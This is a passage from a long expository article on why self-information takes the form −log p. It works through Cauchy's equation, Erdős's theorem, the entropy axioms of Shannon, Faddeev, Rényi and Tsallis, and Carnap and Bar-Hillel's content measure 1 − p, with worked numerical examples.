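In 1905, Georg Hamel showed that Cauchy's equation has other solutions without an extra condition, and he described all of them. They depend on what mathematicians now call a Hamel basis, a set of real numbers such that every real number can be written in exactly one way as a sum of rational multiples of finitely many members of the set.

The numbers ln 2 and ln 3 can both belong to such a basis because neither is a fraction times the other. If one were, some power of 2 would equal a power of 3. Let g(x) be the fraction that multiplies ln 2 when x is written in terms of the basis. If x contains three copies of ln 2 and y contains half a copy, then x + y contains three and a half, so g is additive. But g is not of the form cx, because g(ln 2) = 1 while g(ln 3) = 0.

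This function assigns information 1 to a probability of 1/2 and 0 to a probability of 1/3. A probability of 1/6 gets 1 + 0 = 1, as additivity requires. A probability of 2/3 corresponds to x = ln 3 − ln 2, so it gets −1. The probability 3^630.92/2^1000, about 0.9893, corresponds to x = 1,000 ln 2 − 630.92 ln 3, so it gets 1,000. The probability 2^1000/3^630.94, about 0.9888, gets −1,000. Larger exponents produce even larger positive and negative values, and these occur arbitrarily close to any given probability. A graph of the function would look like a cloud of points covering the whole plane to the right of x = 0.

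One can calculate these examples because they involve only 2 and 3. Defining g for every probability requires a complete basis, and nobody has a rule for writing one down. Picking numbers one at a time, each of which cannot be built from the earlier ones, never completes a basis, even if the list is endless. The proof that a Hamel basis exists therefore uses the axiom of choice, which states that one member can be chosen from each set in any collection of non-empty sets, even when no rule specifies the choices. The proof does not provide an explicit example of a basis.

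Mathematicians who reject the axiom of choice can consistently assume that no erratic solutions exist. As *Entropy and Diversity* recounts, Robert Solovay showed in 1970 that the other standard axioms of set theory are consistent with all functions on the real numbers being measurable. If they are all measurable, Fréchet's theorem implies that every solution of Cauchy's equation is a straight line. Whether additivity alone forces the logarithm therefore depends on which axioms of set theory one accepts, but additivity and non-negativity together force it either way.

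Erratic functions are harder to exclude when one starts from the average information in a set of outcomes. Csiszár (2008), in *Axiomatic Characterizations of Information Measures*, describes how Aczél and Daróczy solved an equation for the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answers have probabilities x and 1 − x. Every solution has the form

x h(x) + (1 − x) h(1 − x)

where h is any function that satisfies the additivity equation, including Hamel's. Daróczy and Gyula Maksa found that requiring this expression to be positive does not make it Shannon's entropy, although Diderrich had shown that a limit on its size does. An erratic h takes negative values at some probabilities, but the weighted sum can still be positive. Requiring each event separately to carry a non-negative amount excludes these functions at once.

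### When only some probabilities are available

The proof assumes that f has a value at every probability from 1 down to 0, but a smaller range is enough. *Gleason-type Theorems from Cauchy's Functional Equation* (2019) proves that the solution is still linear when x runs only from 0 to some limit a, and additivity applies only when x + y is no greater than a. The solution must also meet any one of several conditions, such as having a lower bound. So a measure that covers only events with probabilities of at least one in a thousand still has to be logarithmic.

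Gaps in the range matter much more. Suppose that the only probabilities are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, as in Hartley's choices among equally likely possibilities. Write F(n) for the information f(1/n). Additivity becomes

F(mn) = F(m) + F(n)

for whole numbers m and n. Every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, so one can choose the value of F at each prime freely, and additivity then determines the rest. The simplest choice is 1 for every prime, which makes F(n) the number of prime factors of n, counting repeats. The mathematics blogger Cook gives 12 as an example, which scores 3 because it equals 2 × 2 × 3.

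This measure is additive, never negative, and zero for an event that is certain, but its values are absurd. It gives 3 for a probability of 1/8, since 8 = 2 × 2 × 2, but only 2 for the smaller probability 1/9, since 9 = 3 × 3. Finding one object among 1,024 would provide 10 units of information, but finding one among 1,021 would provide only 1, the same as a coin toss, because 1,021 is prime.

On the full range, non-negativity excludes the prime count. Since 1/9 = 1/8 × 8/9, additivity gives

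f(8/9) = f(1/9) − f(1/8) = 2 − 3 = −1

The earlier proof that non-negativity implies monotonicity uses quotients like 8/9. When these are not available, the proof fails and monotonicity must be a separate assumption.

The continuity axiom doesn't rule out the prime count here. Each available probability 1/n has a gap on either side, so there are no arbitrarily small changes to test, and every function on this set is continuous in the ordinary sense.

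### Erdős's theorem

Erdős (1946) proved in *On the Distribution Function of Additive Functions* that if F is additive on the whole numbers and never decreases, then F(n) = c log n for some constant c. The number of prime factors, counted with repetition, is additive but falls from 3 at n = 8 to 2 at n = 9, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

The squeeze argument used for 0.3 also proves this version, and *Entropy and Diversity* presents it in a form that follows the mathematician Aleksandr Khinchin. If F(2) = 1, then 10 F(3) must lie between 15 and 16 by monotonicity, because 3¹⁰ = 59,049 lies between 2¹⁵ = 32,768 and 2¹⁶ = 65,536. The same comparison with 3¹⁰⁰ puts F(3) between 1.58 and 1.59, and higher powers narrow the range toward log₂ 3, about 1.585. The proof compares only whole numbers, so it doesn't need values of F at fractions. The same reasoning completes Hartley's argument.

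Erdős's result is stronger than this, because he required F(mn) = F(m) + F(n) only when m and n have no common factor. His version also excludes functions such as the number of different prime factors. Cook points out that this function gives 2 for 20, but 1 for 2 and 2 for 10, which add up to 3. The squeeze no longer works under the weaker assumption, because it relies on F(3¹⁰) being ten times F(3). Erdős instead proved that additive functions whose values cluster together stay close to a multiple of the logarithm, and deduced the result from this general theorem.

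He also proved that F must be a multiple of the logarithm if F(n + 1) − F(n) tends to zero as n grows. This condition serves the same purpose for reciprocals as continuity does for the full range, because 1/n and 1/(n + 1) are close together when n is large. The prime count does not meet the condition, since it jumps from three prime factors at 1,023 to ten at 1,024 and makes larger jumps at higher values of n.

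This second theorem matters for information theory because some derivations of entropy assume continuity without assuming that uncertainty grows with the number of possibilities. According to Csiszár, the key step in Shannon's 1948 proof was showing that n equally likely outcomes have entropy c log n, and Shannon assumed that this entropy increases with n. D. K. Faddeev later replaced that assumption with others and needed the theorem on differences, which he rediscovered. Rényi found both existing proofs "rather complicated" and gave a shorter one.

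Rényi's proof fixes a whole number N above 1 and subtracts from F the multiple of log n that equals F at N. The remainder, G, is additive, equals zero at N, and changes very little between large neighbouring numbers. The proof estimates G(n) by stepping down from n to the nearest multiple of N, which takes fewer than N steps, and then dividing by N. The steps change G only slightly, and the division leaves it unchanged because G(N) = 0. Repeating this about log n/log N times reduces n to a small number. Since the changes shrink towards zero for large numbers, their total is negligible compared with log n, so F(n)/log n approaches F(N)/log N as n grows. This limit can't depend on the choice of N, so F(N)/log N is the same for every N.

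Erdős conjectured that both conditions could allow exceptions, as long as the exceptions make up a vanishing share of the whole numbers. In 1988, Adolf Hildebrand proved the conjecture about differences. In *On Sárközy's Local Extrema Conjectures*, Mangerel (2026) reports a recent proof of the conjecture about monotonicity, which was found with the help of AI and relies on a theorem from his earlier paper.

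That earlier paper, *Additive functions in short intervals, gaps and a conjecture of Erdős* (2021), explains why the share of exceptions must vanish, not just be small. We can alter the logarithm at a single large prime. For example, let F(n) be log₂ n minus 1 for every factor of 1,009 in n. This function is additive and never negative, but it is not a multiple of the logarithm. It decreases only when n reaches a multiple of 1,009, about once in a thousand steps.

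### A finite set of outcomes

Events in a single roll of a die can have only the probabilities 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 5/6 and 1. Reem warns that when Cauchy's equation applies only to a restricted set of numbers, it can have other solutions even under strong regularity conditions. The die is an example, because the rival measure in the table satisfies every axiom.

| Event on one roll | Probability | Rival measure | −log₂ p |
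|---|---|---|---|
| Anything but a six | 5/6 | 0.2 | 0.263 |
| Four or less | 2/3 | 0.4 | 0.585 |
| An even number | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| A multiple of three | 1/3 | 1.4 | 1.585 |
| A six | 1/6 | 2.4 | 2.585 |

The rival measure depends only on probability, is never negative, and rises as probability falls. It is also additive wherever additivity applies. "Even" and "a multiple of three" are independent, and both occur only on a six, which has the value 1 + 1.4 = 2.4. "Even" and "four or less" are also independent, and both occur only on a two or a four, an event with probability 1/3 and value 1 + 0.4 = 1.4. Apart from pairs that include a certain or an impossible event, every independent pair on one roll has the same probabilities as one of these two examples. Additivity therefore gives only two equations, too few to determine the values.

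A second roll excludes this rival. The chance that both rolls show four or less is 4/9, which is below 1/2, so the pair should carry at least 1 bit, but the rival gives it only 0.8. Any measure that satisfies the axioms must therefore assign at least 0.5 bits to a single "four or less". Three such results have probability 8/27, which is more than 1/4, so together they carry at most 2 bits, and each carries at most 0.667. Ten rolls narrow the range to between 0.5 and 0.6, and a hundred to between 0.58 and 0.59. The range shrinks to the logarithm's value alone only as the number of rolls grows without limit.

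The proof also covers events that don't repeat, such as a particular election, as long as the same measure applies to an unlimited supply of coin tosses. Ten tosses have 1,024 equally likely results, so some event defined by them has probability 307/1024 (about 0.2998) and another has probability 308/1024 (about 0.3008). Further tosses can repeat these events as often as necessary, so the squeeze argument gives them their logarithmic values, 1.738 and 1.733 bits. If a candidate has a 0.3 chance of winning, monotonicity puts the information in that victory between these two values, and longer series of tosses bring the bounds as close to 1.737 bits as we like.

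## From one outcome to the average over all outcomes

Before an experiment, nobody knows which outcome will occur, so nobody knows how much self-information it will provide. They can still calculate the average. Suppose a draw has three possible results, with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. These carry 1, 1.585 and 2.585 bits, and weighting each amount by its probability gives

(1/2 × 1) + (1/3 × 1.585) + (1/6 × 2.585) = 1.459 bits

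This is the entropy of the draw. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the formula is

H(p₁, …, pₙ) = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ)

No single draw provides 1.459 bits, but the average over a long series of independent draws almost certainly comes close to it.

Aczél adopts the convention that an impossible outcome contributes nothing to the average, even though its self-information is infinite by convention. Each outcome's self-information is weighted by its probability p, and the product p log₂(1/p) approaches zero as p does. A one-in-a-thousand outcome contributes about 0.01 bits, and a one-in-a-million outcome contributes about 0.00002 bits.

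This calculation takes the information in each outcome as given. In 1948, Shannon instead set requirements for the average without first deciding how much information each outcome carries.

### Shannon's three requirements

Shannon wanted a measure of how uncertain we are about an outcome when we know only the probabilities. He called it H and required three things of it:

- Continuity: small changes in the probabilities make only small changes in H.
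- Growth: when n outcomes are equally likely, H increases with n.
- Staging: when a choice takes place in two stages, H for the whole choice equals H for the first stage plus H for each possible second stage, weighted by the probability of reaching it.

His example of staging uses the probabilities above. Toss a fair coin. Heads settles the matter, and tails leads to a second choice between two results with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The three final results have probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so staging requires

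H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) = H(1/2, 1/2) + 1/2 × H(2/3, 1/3)

The second term has a weight of 1/2 because the second choice happens only half the time. The entropy formula passes the test, since it gives 1 bit for the coin and 0.918 bits for the second choice, and 1 + 1/2 × 0.918 = 1.459 bits.

Single outcomes obey a similar rule: I(A and B) = I(A) + I(B | A). Averaging it over all outcomes gives the staging requirement, but Shannon assumed only the averaged version.

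He proved that the three requirements leave only the entropy formula, multiplied by a positive constant that sets the unit.

### Where the logarithm enters the proof

Write A(n) for the value of H when n outcomes are equally likely. A choice among 6 equally likely objects can take place in two stages, by picking one of 2 boxes and then one of the 3 objects inside. Whichever box comes up, the second stage has uncertainty A(3), so staging gives A(6) = A(2) + A(3). In general,

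A(st) = A(s) + A(t)

This is the additivity equation for whole numbers. Because A(n) must also increase with n, it must be a logarithm. Shannon proved that A(n) = A(2) log₂ n by bounding a power of one number between consecutive powers of another.

Unequal probabilities reduce to equal ones. Roll a fair die and report only whether it shows 1 to 3, 4 or 5, or 6. These reports have probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. We can learn the exact number in two stages, first the report and then the number within the reported group, so

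A(6) = H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) + 1/2 × A(3) + 1/3 × A(2) + 1/6 × A(1)

If a coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty, A(n) is log₂ n, and rearranging gives H = 2.585 − 0.792 − 0.333 − 0 = 1.459.

The same method works for any rational probabilities, as the course notes *Shannon's Theorem* show in full. We write each pᵢ as nᵢ/N, with a common denominator N, and split N equally likely possibilities into groups of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on. Then H is log N minus the average of log nᵢ, weighted by the pᵢ. This equals the weighted average of −log pᵢ, because N/nᵢ = 1/pᵢ. Continuity extends the result to irrational probabilities.

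The logarithm comes from the case of equally likely outcomes, and subtraction then gives −log p for outcomes that are not equally likely. Learning the exact number rolled on a fair die provides log₂ 6 bits of information. Someone told only that the roll was "4 or 5" still needs log₂ 2 bits to identify the number, so the message provided log₂ 6 − log₂ 2 = log₂ 3 bits, which is the self-information of an event with probability 1/3.

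### Axioms for the average, not for an event

Shannon's three requirements all concern the entropy H, which is an average over all outcomes, though popular accounts often credit him with axioms for a single event. Under those axioms, an event that is certain carries no information, rarer events carry more, and the information from independent events adds.

Shannon opens his paper with "the information produced when one message is chosen" from a set of equally likely messages, and follows Hartley in measuring it by the logarithm of the number of messages. When probabilities differ, he uses the logarithm of 1/p several times, but only for whole messages. He proved that for nearly all long messages from a source, this logarithm divided by the number of symbols is close to H. He built a binary code in which each codeword's length exceeds log₂(1/p) by less than one digit. He also observed that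 in a good code, the duration of a long message's signal is roughly proportional to the logarithm of 1/p.

Shannon therefore used the quantity, but he did not name it in either part of the 1948 paper or present it as the information gained from one outcome. Fano took that step the following year. Shannon also did not rest his theory on the axioms he stated, since he called them and the theorem "in no way necessary for the present theory".

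### Weaker requirements for the average

In 1956, D. K. Faddeev found a shorter route to the same formula. He replaced the general staging requirement with a rule for splitting one outcome in two:

H(tp₁, (1 − t)p₁, p₂, …, pₙ) = H(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ) + p₁ × H(t, 1 − t)

He assumed continuity only for experiments with two outcomes and dropped the growth requirement. Instead, he assumed symmetry, meaning that the order of the probabilities doesn't affect the entropy. Rényi judged this the simplest set of postulates for entropy, although without the growth requirement the proof needs a harder theorem about differences, which Erdős had proved ten years earlier.

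Shannon did not assume symmetry. It follows from his proof, because the final formula gives the same value in any order. A comment on *Functional Equations II* (2017), a mathematics blog post, points out that Faddeev's theorem can also do without the assumption, which its writer had found "near-unthinkable". Whether symmetry is redundant depends on how one states the splitting rule. If only the first outcome on the list can split, as in the equation above, symmetry is essential. Without it, one could choose any continuous function for two-outcome experiments and use the rule to build values for longer lists. If every outcome can split, one can build a list of three by splitting either the first or the second of two outcomes. Both ways must give the same value, and this requirement makes a separate symmetry assumption unnecessary.

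Csiszár reports that Helge Tverberg weakened the continuity assumption to integrability and P. M. Lee weakened it to measurability, while keeping Faddeev's splitting rule.

The splitting rule itself is the least obvious of the requirements, because it fixes the exact weight of the second stage. Aczél, Forte and Ng (1974), in *Why the Shannon and Hartley entropies are ‘natural’*, did without it. They assumed symmetry and three other properties:

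- Expansibility: adding an outcome of probability zero changes nothing.
- Additivity: the entropy of two independent experiments together is the sum of their entropies.
- Subadditivity: the entropy of any two experiments together is at most the sum of their entropies.

Subadditivity holds for averages, although it fails for single events, as the eight-sided die showed. It also replaces a regularity condition here, since the list includes no condition on continuity or growth. Csiszár considers this the most intuitively appealing of the axiomatic results.

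Besides Shannon's formula, the four properties allow the Hartley entropy, which is the logarithm of the number of outcomes with positive probability, and any sum of the two with non-negative weights. The Hartley entropy ignores how likely the possible outcomes are. For a ticket in the thousand-ticket lottery, it gives 1 bit because the ticket may win or lose, whereas Shannon's formula gives 0.011 bits. The Hartley entropy also jumps from 0 to 1 bit when the probability of winning rises from zero to any positive value below one, so requiring continuity for two-outcome experiments excludes it.

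According to Aczél, Forte later excluded the Hartley measure in another way, by requiring subadditivity to hold even after the observer has learned the result of a third experiment. Suppose two more coins are tossed only if a first coin lands heads. There are then five possible results, one for tails and four for heads. By the Hartley measure, once the first toss is known, the other two coins together add log₂ 5 − log₂ 2 = 1.32 bits. Separately, each adds log₂ 3 − log₂ 2 = 0.585 bits, for a total of 1.17. The two coins therefore add more together than the sum of what they add separately, which Forte's condition forbids.

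### Changing the way of averaging

Rényi again started from single outcomes, deriving log₂(1/p) for an outcome of probability p. He then needed a postulate to combine outcomes. He first assumed that the entropy of a combined list is the weighted arithmetic mean of the entropies of its parts, which gives Shannon's formula. Then he considered using a different mean.

You can compute many kinds of mean by applying some function g to each value, taking the ordinary weighted average of the results, and applying the inverse of g to that average. If g squares each number, for example, this gives the root mean square.

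Additivity excludes most of these. If we toss an independent fair coin alongside the three-way draw, every result has exactly 1 bit more self-information, so an additive average must also rise by 1 bit. The root mean square of the self-informations rises by only 0.958, from 1.566 to 2.524. Rényi used a general version of this test to show that g must be either linear, which gives the arithmetic mean, or exponential. His proof dealt with a related quantity, the information gained when one set of probabilities replaces another. He left the case of entropy open, and Csiszár credits Daróczy with settling it.

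The exponential functions are g(x) = 2^((1−α)x), where α is a positive number other than 1. They give what Rényi called the entropy of order α:

H_α = log₂(p₁^α + p₂^α + … + pₙ^α) / (1 − α)

As α approaches 1, this approaches Shannon's entropy.

For order 2, g(x) is 2^(−x), which turns each self-information back into a probability. In the three-way draw, the values 1, 1.585 and 2.585 become 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Their weighted average is 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/36 = 7/18, and converting back gives −log₂(7/18), or 1.363 bits. The fraction 7/18 is also the probability that two independent draws give the same result.

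For order 1/2, g(x) is 2^(x/2), which turns each self-information into 1/√p. The weighted average is the sum of the square roots of the probabilities, 0.707 + 0.577 + 0.408 = 1.693. Taking the base-2 logarithm of this average and doubling it reverses g and gives 1.519 bits.

Both results average the same three self-informations with the same weights. Orders α below 1 give more influence to rare outcomes, while those above 1 favor common ones. As α approaches 0, the value rises to log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, the Hartley entropy. As α grows without limit, the value falls to 1 bit, the self-information of the most likely outcome.

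All these entropies are additive for independent experiments. The sum of the p^α for a pair of experiments is the product of the separate sums, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. For example, adding a fair coin flip to the draw halves the sum of squares from 7/18 to 7/36, which raises the entropy of order 2 from 1.363 to 2.363 bits.

The staging requirement distinguishes them. The last column below is the entropy of a fair coin plus half the entropy of the second choice.

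| Order | All at once (bits) | In two stages (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.519 | 1.479 |
| 1 (Shannon) | 1.459 | 1.459 |
| 2 | 1.363 | 1.424 |

Rényi concluded that additivity is "much weaker" than Faddeev's splitting rule. *An Intrinsic Characterization of Shannon's and Rényi's Entropy* (2024) separates the staging requirement into additivity and a condition on a single elementary distribution. The other Rényi entropies are additive but fail the staging requirement, so they must fail the second condition.

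They can also break subadditivity, the rule that the entropy of two answers together is at most the sum of their separate entropies. Aczél, Forte and Ng exclude them by requiring this rule. For example, Ann and Bob each hold one ticket in a raffle with ten tickets and one winner. The entropy of order 2 is 0.286 bits for whether Ann wins and the same for whether Bob wins, which adds up to 0.573 bits (summed before rounding). For both answers together it is 0.599 bits, which is more than the sum. Shannon's entropy obeys the rule here, with 0.938 bits for the sum and 0.922 bits for the pair.

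The axioms for a single event therefore determine the amounts to be averaged, but not which kind of average to use. There is still a good argument for the arithmetic mean. If the information from independent draws adds, the total from a long series divided by the number of draws approaches the arithmetic mean rather than any other mean. The other Rényi entropies suit other purposes. Csiszár mentions cryptography, random search, and codes whose penalty grows exponentially with length, and Landsman places them within the theory of statistical hypothesis testing.

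### From the average back to one outcome

Shannon's theorem on its own does not determine how much information one outcome carries. We could assign 1.459 bits to every result of the three-way draw, whatever its probability, and the average would still be 1.459 bits. But the information in an outcome would then depend on the whole list of probabilities, which violates the axiom that events with the same probability carry the same information.

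Suppose, then, that an outcome of probability p always carries f(p), and that H is the ordinary weighted average of these amounts. Yes-or-no questions are still not enough to determine f. Consider the rival

f(p) = ((1 − p)/p) × log₂(1/(1 − p))

with f(1) = 0. It gives 1 bit for a coin toss. For a die, it gives 1.315 bits to a six and 0.517 to any other result, where the logarithm gives 2.585 and 0.263. Yet both measures have the same average, 0.650 bits. The rival simply exchanges the contributions that the two answers make to the entropy, so it matches Shannon's formula on every yes-or-no question. It is never negative and it rises as probability falls, but it stays below 1.443 bits however rare the event.

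Three outcomes expose the difference. For probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the rival's average is 1.109 bits instead of 1.459. No other non-negative rival does better. To see why, let d(p) be the amount by which an outcome's contribution to the average, p × f(p), exceeds its contribution to Shannon's entropy. If f always gives the right average, the values of d must add up to zero on every list of probabilities. Take the list p, q, r and then merge the first two outcomes:

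d(p) + d(q) + d(r) = 0

d(p + q) + d(r) = 0

Subtracting gives d(p + q) = d(p) + d(q), which is Cauchy's equation again. Since f is never negative, d(p) is never below the minimum of p log₂ p, about −0.531. Any solution with a lower bound is a constant multiple of p. A list with one certain outcome has entropy zero, so d(1) = 0, the constant is zero, and f(p) = −log₂ p. Fano's step from the average to the single outcome is therefore valid if information depends only on probability, is never negative, and is averaged in the ordinary way.

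An older theorem assumes even less about entropy. Csiszár reports that T. W. Chaundy and J. B. McLeod assumed only that entropy is additive and is a sum of terms, each a continuous function of one probability, and obtained Shannon's formula up to a constant factor. Daróczy later showed that if the terms are measurable and vanish at probability zero, it is enough to assume additivity for a three-outcome experiment combined with a two-outcome one. Assuming additivity only for two experiments with two outcomes each is not enough.

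Even without specifying the type of mean, H determines f for some probabilities. When n outcomes are equally likely, each has the value f(1/n), and any mean of n equal numbers is that number. So f(1/n) must equal H, which is log₂ n in this case. Every Rényi entropy also equals log₂ n here, for the same reason. But no list of equally likely outcomes includes a probability of 2/3, so this argument doesn't determine f(2/3).

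## Measures that give up additivity

Every derivation so far assumes that the information in independent events adds, either for the events themselves or for their averages. The content measure 1 − p, the main rival to self-information, is also additive, but over different pairs of statements.

### Content as what a statement rules out

The idea behind 1 − p owes much to the philosopher of science Karl Popper, who wanted scientists to prefer bold theories to safe ones. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), first published in German in 1934, Popper wrote that "the more a statement forbids, the more it says". One of his examples is the law that all heavenly bodies with closed orbits move in circles. It implies that the planets move in circles, and also that they move in ellipses, since a circle is a special ellipse. Any observation that refuted one of these weaker laws would also refute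 the stronger one, so the stronger law is easier to refute and less probable.

Popper gave tautologies a degree of falsifiability of 0 and contradictions a degree of 1, but he doubted that anyone could assign degrees in between without arbitrary choices. He treated "all planets move in circles" and "all heavenly bodies move in ellipses" as incomparable because neither implies the other. He later added that a numerical measure covering all statements must contain an "arbitrary, extra-logical element".

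Carnap and Bar-Hillel made that choice openly. They assigned a probability to every possible state of a small artificial world and measured a statement's content by the total probability of the states it rules out, which is 1 − p. *Semantic Information* (Bar-Hillel and Carnap, 1953) brought the theory to philosophers of science. Popper's principle gives no reason to prefer their content measure to self-information, because both rise as probability falls, but the two measures differ in how they add.

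### Two kinds of addition

In their census of three inhabitants, with 64 equally likely results, "a is male" rules out 32 results and has content 1/2. "a is female or b is male" rules out only the 16 results in which a is male and b is female, so its content is 1/4. The two statements rule out no result in common, so their contents add. Together they imply that a and b are both male, which rules out 48 results and has content 3/4.

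The statements "a is male" and "b is young" are independent, and each has content 1/2. But both rule out the 16 results in which a is female and b is old. The pair's content includes these results only once, so it is 3/4 instead of 1.

| Statements | Measure | First | Second | Sum | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a is male"; "a is female or b is male" | 1 − p | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
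| | −log₂ p | 1 | 0.415 | 1.415 | 2 |
| "a is male"; "b is young" | 1 − p | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| | −log₂ p | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The content of two statements together is the sum of their contents minus the content they share. They share none when they exhaust the possibilities, so that P(A or B) = 1, and Carnap and Bar-Hillel proved that content is additive in exactly this case. In every other case, their joint content is less than the sum. Content is therefore subadditive for single statements, while self-information is not.

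This kind of addition determines 1 − p just as additivity over independent events determines the logarithm. If A and B exhaust the possibilities, P(A and B) = p + q − 1. Let u = 1 − p and v = 1 − q be the probabilities they rule out, and write g(u) for the information in a statement that rules out u. The requirement becomes

g(u + v) = g(u) + g(v)

whenever u + v is at most 1. This is Cauchy's equation on a limited range, where a regularity condition still forces g to be a multiple of u. Giving a contradiction the value 1 makes the measure 1 − p.

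No useful measure of information can be additive both for independent events and for events of which at least one must occur. Two events of probability 3/4 have a joint probability of 9/16 in the first case and 1/2 in the second. If information f added in both cases, f(9/16) and f(1/2) would both equal 2f(3/4). Since 1/2 = 9/16 × 8/9, additivity over independent events would then make f(8/9) zero. Any run of independent events, each with probability 8/9, would also have zero information. Because a long enough run is less probable than any given event of nonzero probability, monotonicity would make the information of every such event zero too.

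Carnap and Bar-Hillel described this clash as a "conflict of intuitions". It had seemed plausible to them that information adds when two statements have no content in common, and also that it adds when the statements are independent. The second intuition made the shrinking increments of 1 − p look wrong. They concluded that "amount of semantic information" covers at least two ideas, and kept a measure for each. They guessed that common sense would prefer the additivity of self-information, but they also found the subadditivity of content highly intuitive.

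Background knowledge also affects the two measures differently. When someone who knows e learns h, the gain in self-information depends only on the conditional probability P(h | e). The gain in content is P(e) × (1 − P(h | e)), so it also depends on how much the person already knew. For someone who knows the results of ten tosses, learning that a given ticket won the thousand-ticket lottery adds less than 1/1000 to the content.

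A contradiction gets the highest value on both measures, 1 for content and infinity for self-information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) describes a response by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who requires information to be true. He scores a true statement at 1 − θ², where θ is its distance from the situation it describes. A perfectly accurate statement has θ = 0 and scores 1. A tautology has θ = 1 and a contradiction has θ = −1, so both score 0. Floridi gives up the axiom that information depends on probability alone. He also has to separate information from informativeness, because false statements can be useful. If 200 guests are coming to dinner, a caterer learns more from the false report "201 guests" than from the true report "between 100 and 200".

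### A broader equation

For independent events, the content they share is the product of their contents, so

1 − pq = (1 − p) + (1 − q) − (1 − p)(1 − q)

The function 1/p − 1, which is the odds against an event, follows the same rule with a plus sign before the product. Both are solutions of

f(pq) = f(p) + f(q) + c f(p) f(q)

with c = −1 for content and c = 1 for the odds. Setting c = 0 gives ordinary additivity.

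To solve the equation for other values of c, multiply both sides by c and add 1. The right-hand side then factorises:

1 + c f(pq) = (1 + c f(p)) × (1 + c f(q))

So the function m(p) = 1 + c f(p) is multiplicative, meaning that m(pq) = m(p) m(q). It is never negative, because m(p) is the square of m(√p). If m were zero at one probability below 1, it would be zero at all of them, and every uncertain event would carry the same information, −1/c. Monotonicity allows this when ties are permitted, but continuity together with f(1) = 0 excludes it. In the remaining case m is always positive, and its logarithm satisfies the original additivity equation. A regularity condition then gives m(p) = p^k for some constant k, so

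f(p) = (p^k − 1)/c

Content has k = 1 and c = −1, and the odds have k = −1 and c = 1. For f to be positive, k and c must have opposite signs.

To compare members of the family, we can fix the unit by setting f(1/2) = 1, which makes c = 2^(−k) − 1. Content becomes 2(1 − p), with c = −1/2, and the odds still have c = 1. As c approaches 0, so does k. For small k, p^k − 1 is close to k ln p and 2^(−k) − 1 is close to −k ln 2, so their ratio approaches −ln p / ln 2 = −log₂ p.

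Coin tosses make the role of c easier to see. After an event with information f(p), one more independent toss adds 1 + c f(p). The total for n tosses is therefore

1 + (1 + c) + (1 + c)² + … + (1 + c)^(n−1)

This is the balance of a savings account that receives a deposit of 1 every year and earns interest at rate c. When c is negative the savings lose value, and the balance never exceeds −1/c. Even a low rate matters for an improbable event:

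| c | Two coin tosses | A win in the thousand-ticket lottery |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (content, doubled) | 1.5 | 2.00 |
| −0.1 | 1.9 | 6.50 |
| −0.01 | 1.99 | 9.53 |
| 0 (self-information) | 2 | 9.97 |
| 0.01 | 2.01 | 10.42 |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 15.85 |
| 1 (odds against) | 3 | 999 |

The squared logarithm does not belong to the family. It gives two tosses the value 4, which requires c = 2, but the third toss would then have to add 9, and it adds only 5. The squared logarithm obeys a looser rule: convert both amounts to another scale, add them there, and convert the sum back. Ilić, Korbel and colleagues (2021) state this rule in general form in *An overview of generalized entropic forms*. For the squared logarithm, the conversion is a square root. Every continuous, strictly increasing function of self-information that starts at zero obeys some rule of this kind, so the looser rule excludes very little.

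### The entropies of Havrda, Charvát and Tsallis

Averaging (p^k − 1)/c over all outcomes gives

(p₁^α + p₂^α + … + pₙ^α − 1)/c, where α = k + 1

Jan Havrda and František Charvát introduced this quantity in 1967 as the entropy of degree α. The physicist Constantino Tsallis proposed it for statistical mechanics in 1988, and physicists call it the Tsallis entropy. Csiszár notes that Lindhard and Nielsen had already suggested effectively the same entropies for physics and, like Tsallis, did not know of the earlier work in information theory.

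For the draw with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, averaging 1 − p gives the entropy of degree 2, which is 1 − 7/18 = 11/18. This is the probability that two independent draws give different outcomes. Averaging the odds against each outcome, (1 − p)/p, gives the entropy of degree 0, which is the number of possible outcomes minus one, or 2.

These averages combine by the same rule as the events. A fair coin has degree-2 entropy 1/2, so the coin and the draw together have 11/18 + 1/2 − 11/36 = 29/36. The rule for staged choices also still holds, except that each second stage is weighted by p^α instead of p. When the draw starts with a coin toss, the second choice, with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, has degree-2 entropy 4/9, so the total is again 1/2 + 1/4 × 4/9 = 11/18.

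Csiszár finds it remarkable that this staging rule, unlike Shannon's, needs no regularity condition. Part of the reason is visible when we stage two independent experiments P and Q in either order. Write S(P) for the sum of the p^α. The two orders must agree, so

H(P) + S(P) H(Q) = H(Q) + S(Q) H(P)

Rearranging gives H(P)(1 − S(Q)) = H(Q)(1 − S(P)), which makes H(P) a fixed multiple of 1 − S(P) without any limiting argument. Shannon's case, α = 1, needs further assumptions because both sums equal 1 and the equation reduces to 0 = 0. *Axioms and uniqueness theorem of information entropies* (El Kaabouchi and Wang, 2026) proves uniqueness for a family that includes Shannon's entropy, without the usual assumptions of growth and a maximum at equal probabilities.

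Entropies of degree 1 or more are also subadditive. In Ann and Bob's raffle, where the Rényi entropy of order 2 was not subadditive, the entropy of degree 2 is 0.18 for each answer and 0.34 for the pair, which is less than the sum of 0.36. Yet one can calculate either entropy from the other, since both depend only on the sum of the squared probabilities.

The entropy of degree 2 has several uses outside physics. Csiszár mentions bounds on the probability of error when a statistician chooses among hypotheses, and codes for identification, where a receiver wants to know only whether a particular message was sent. In physics, Tsallis's entropy is meant for systems with strong interactions and correlations, which may not visit all the states that the standard theory assumes they do.

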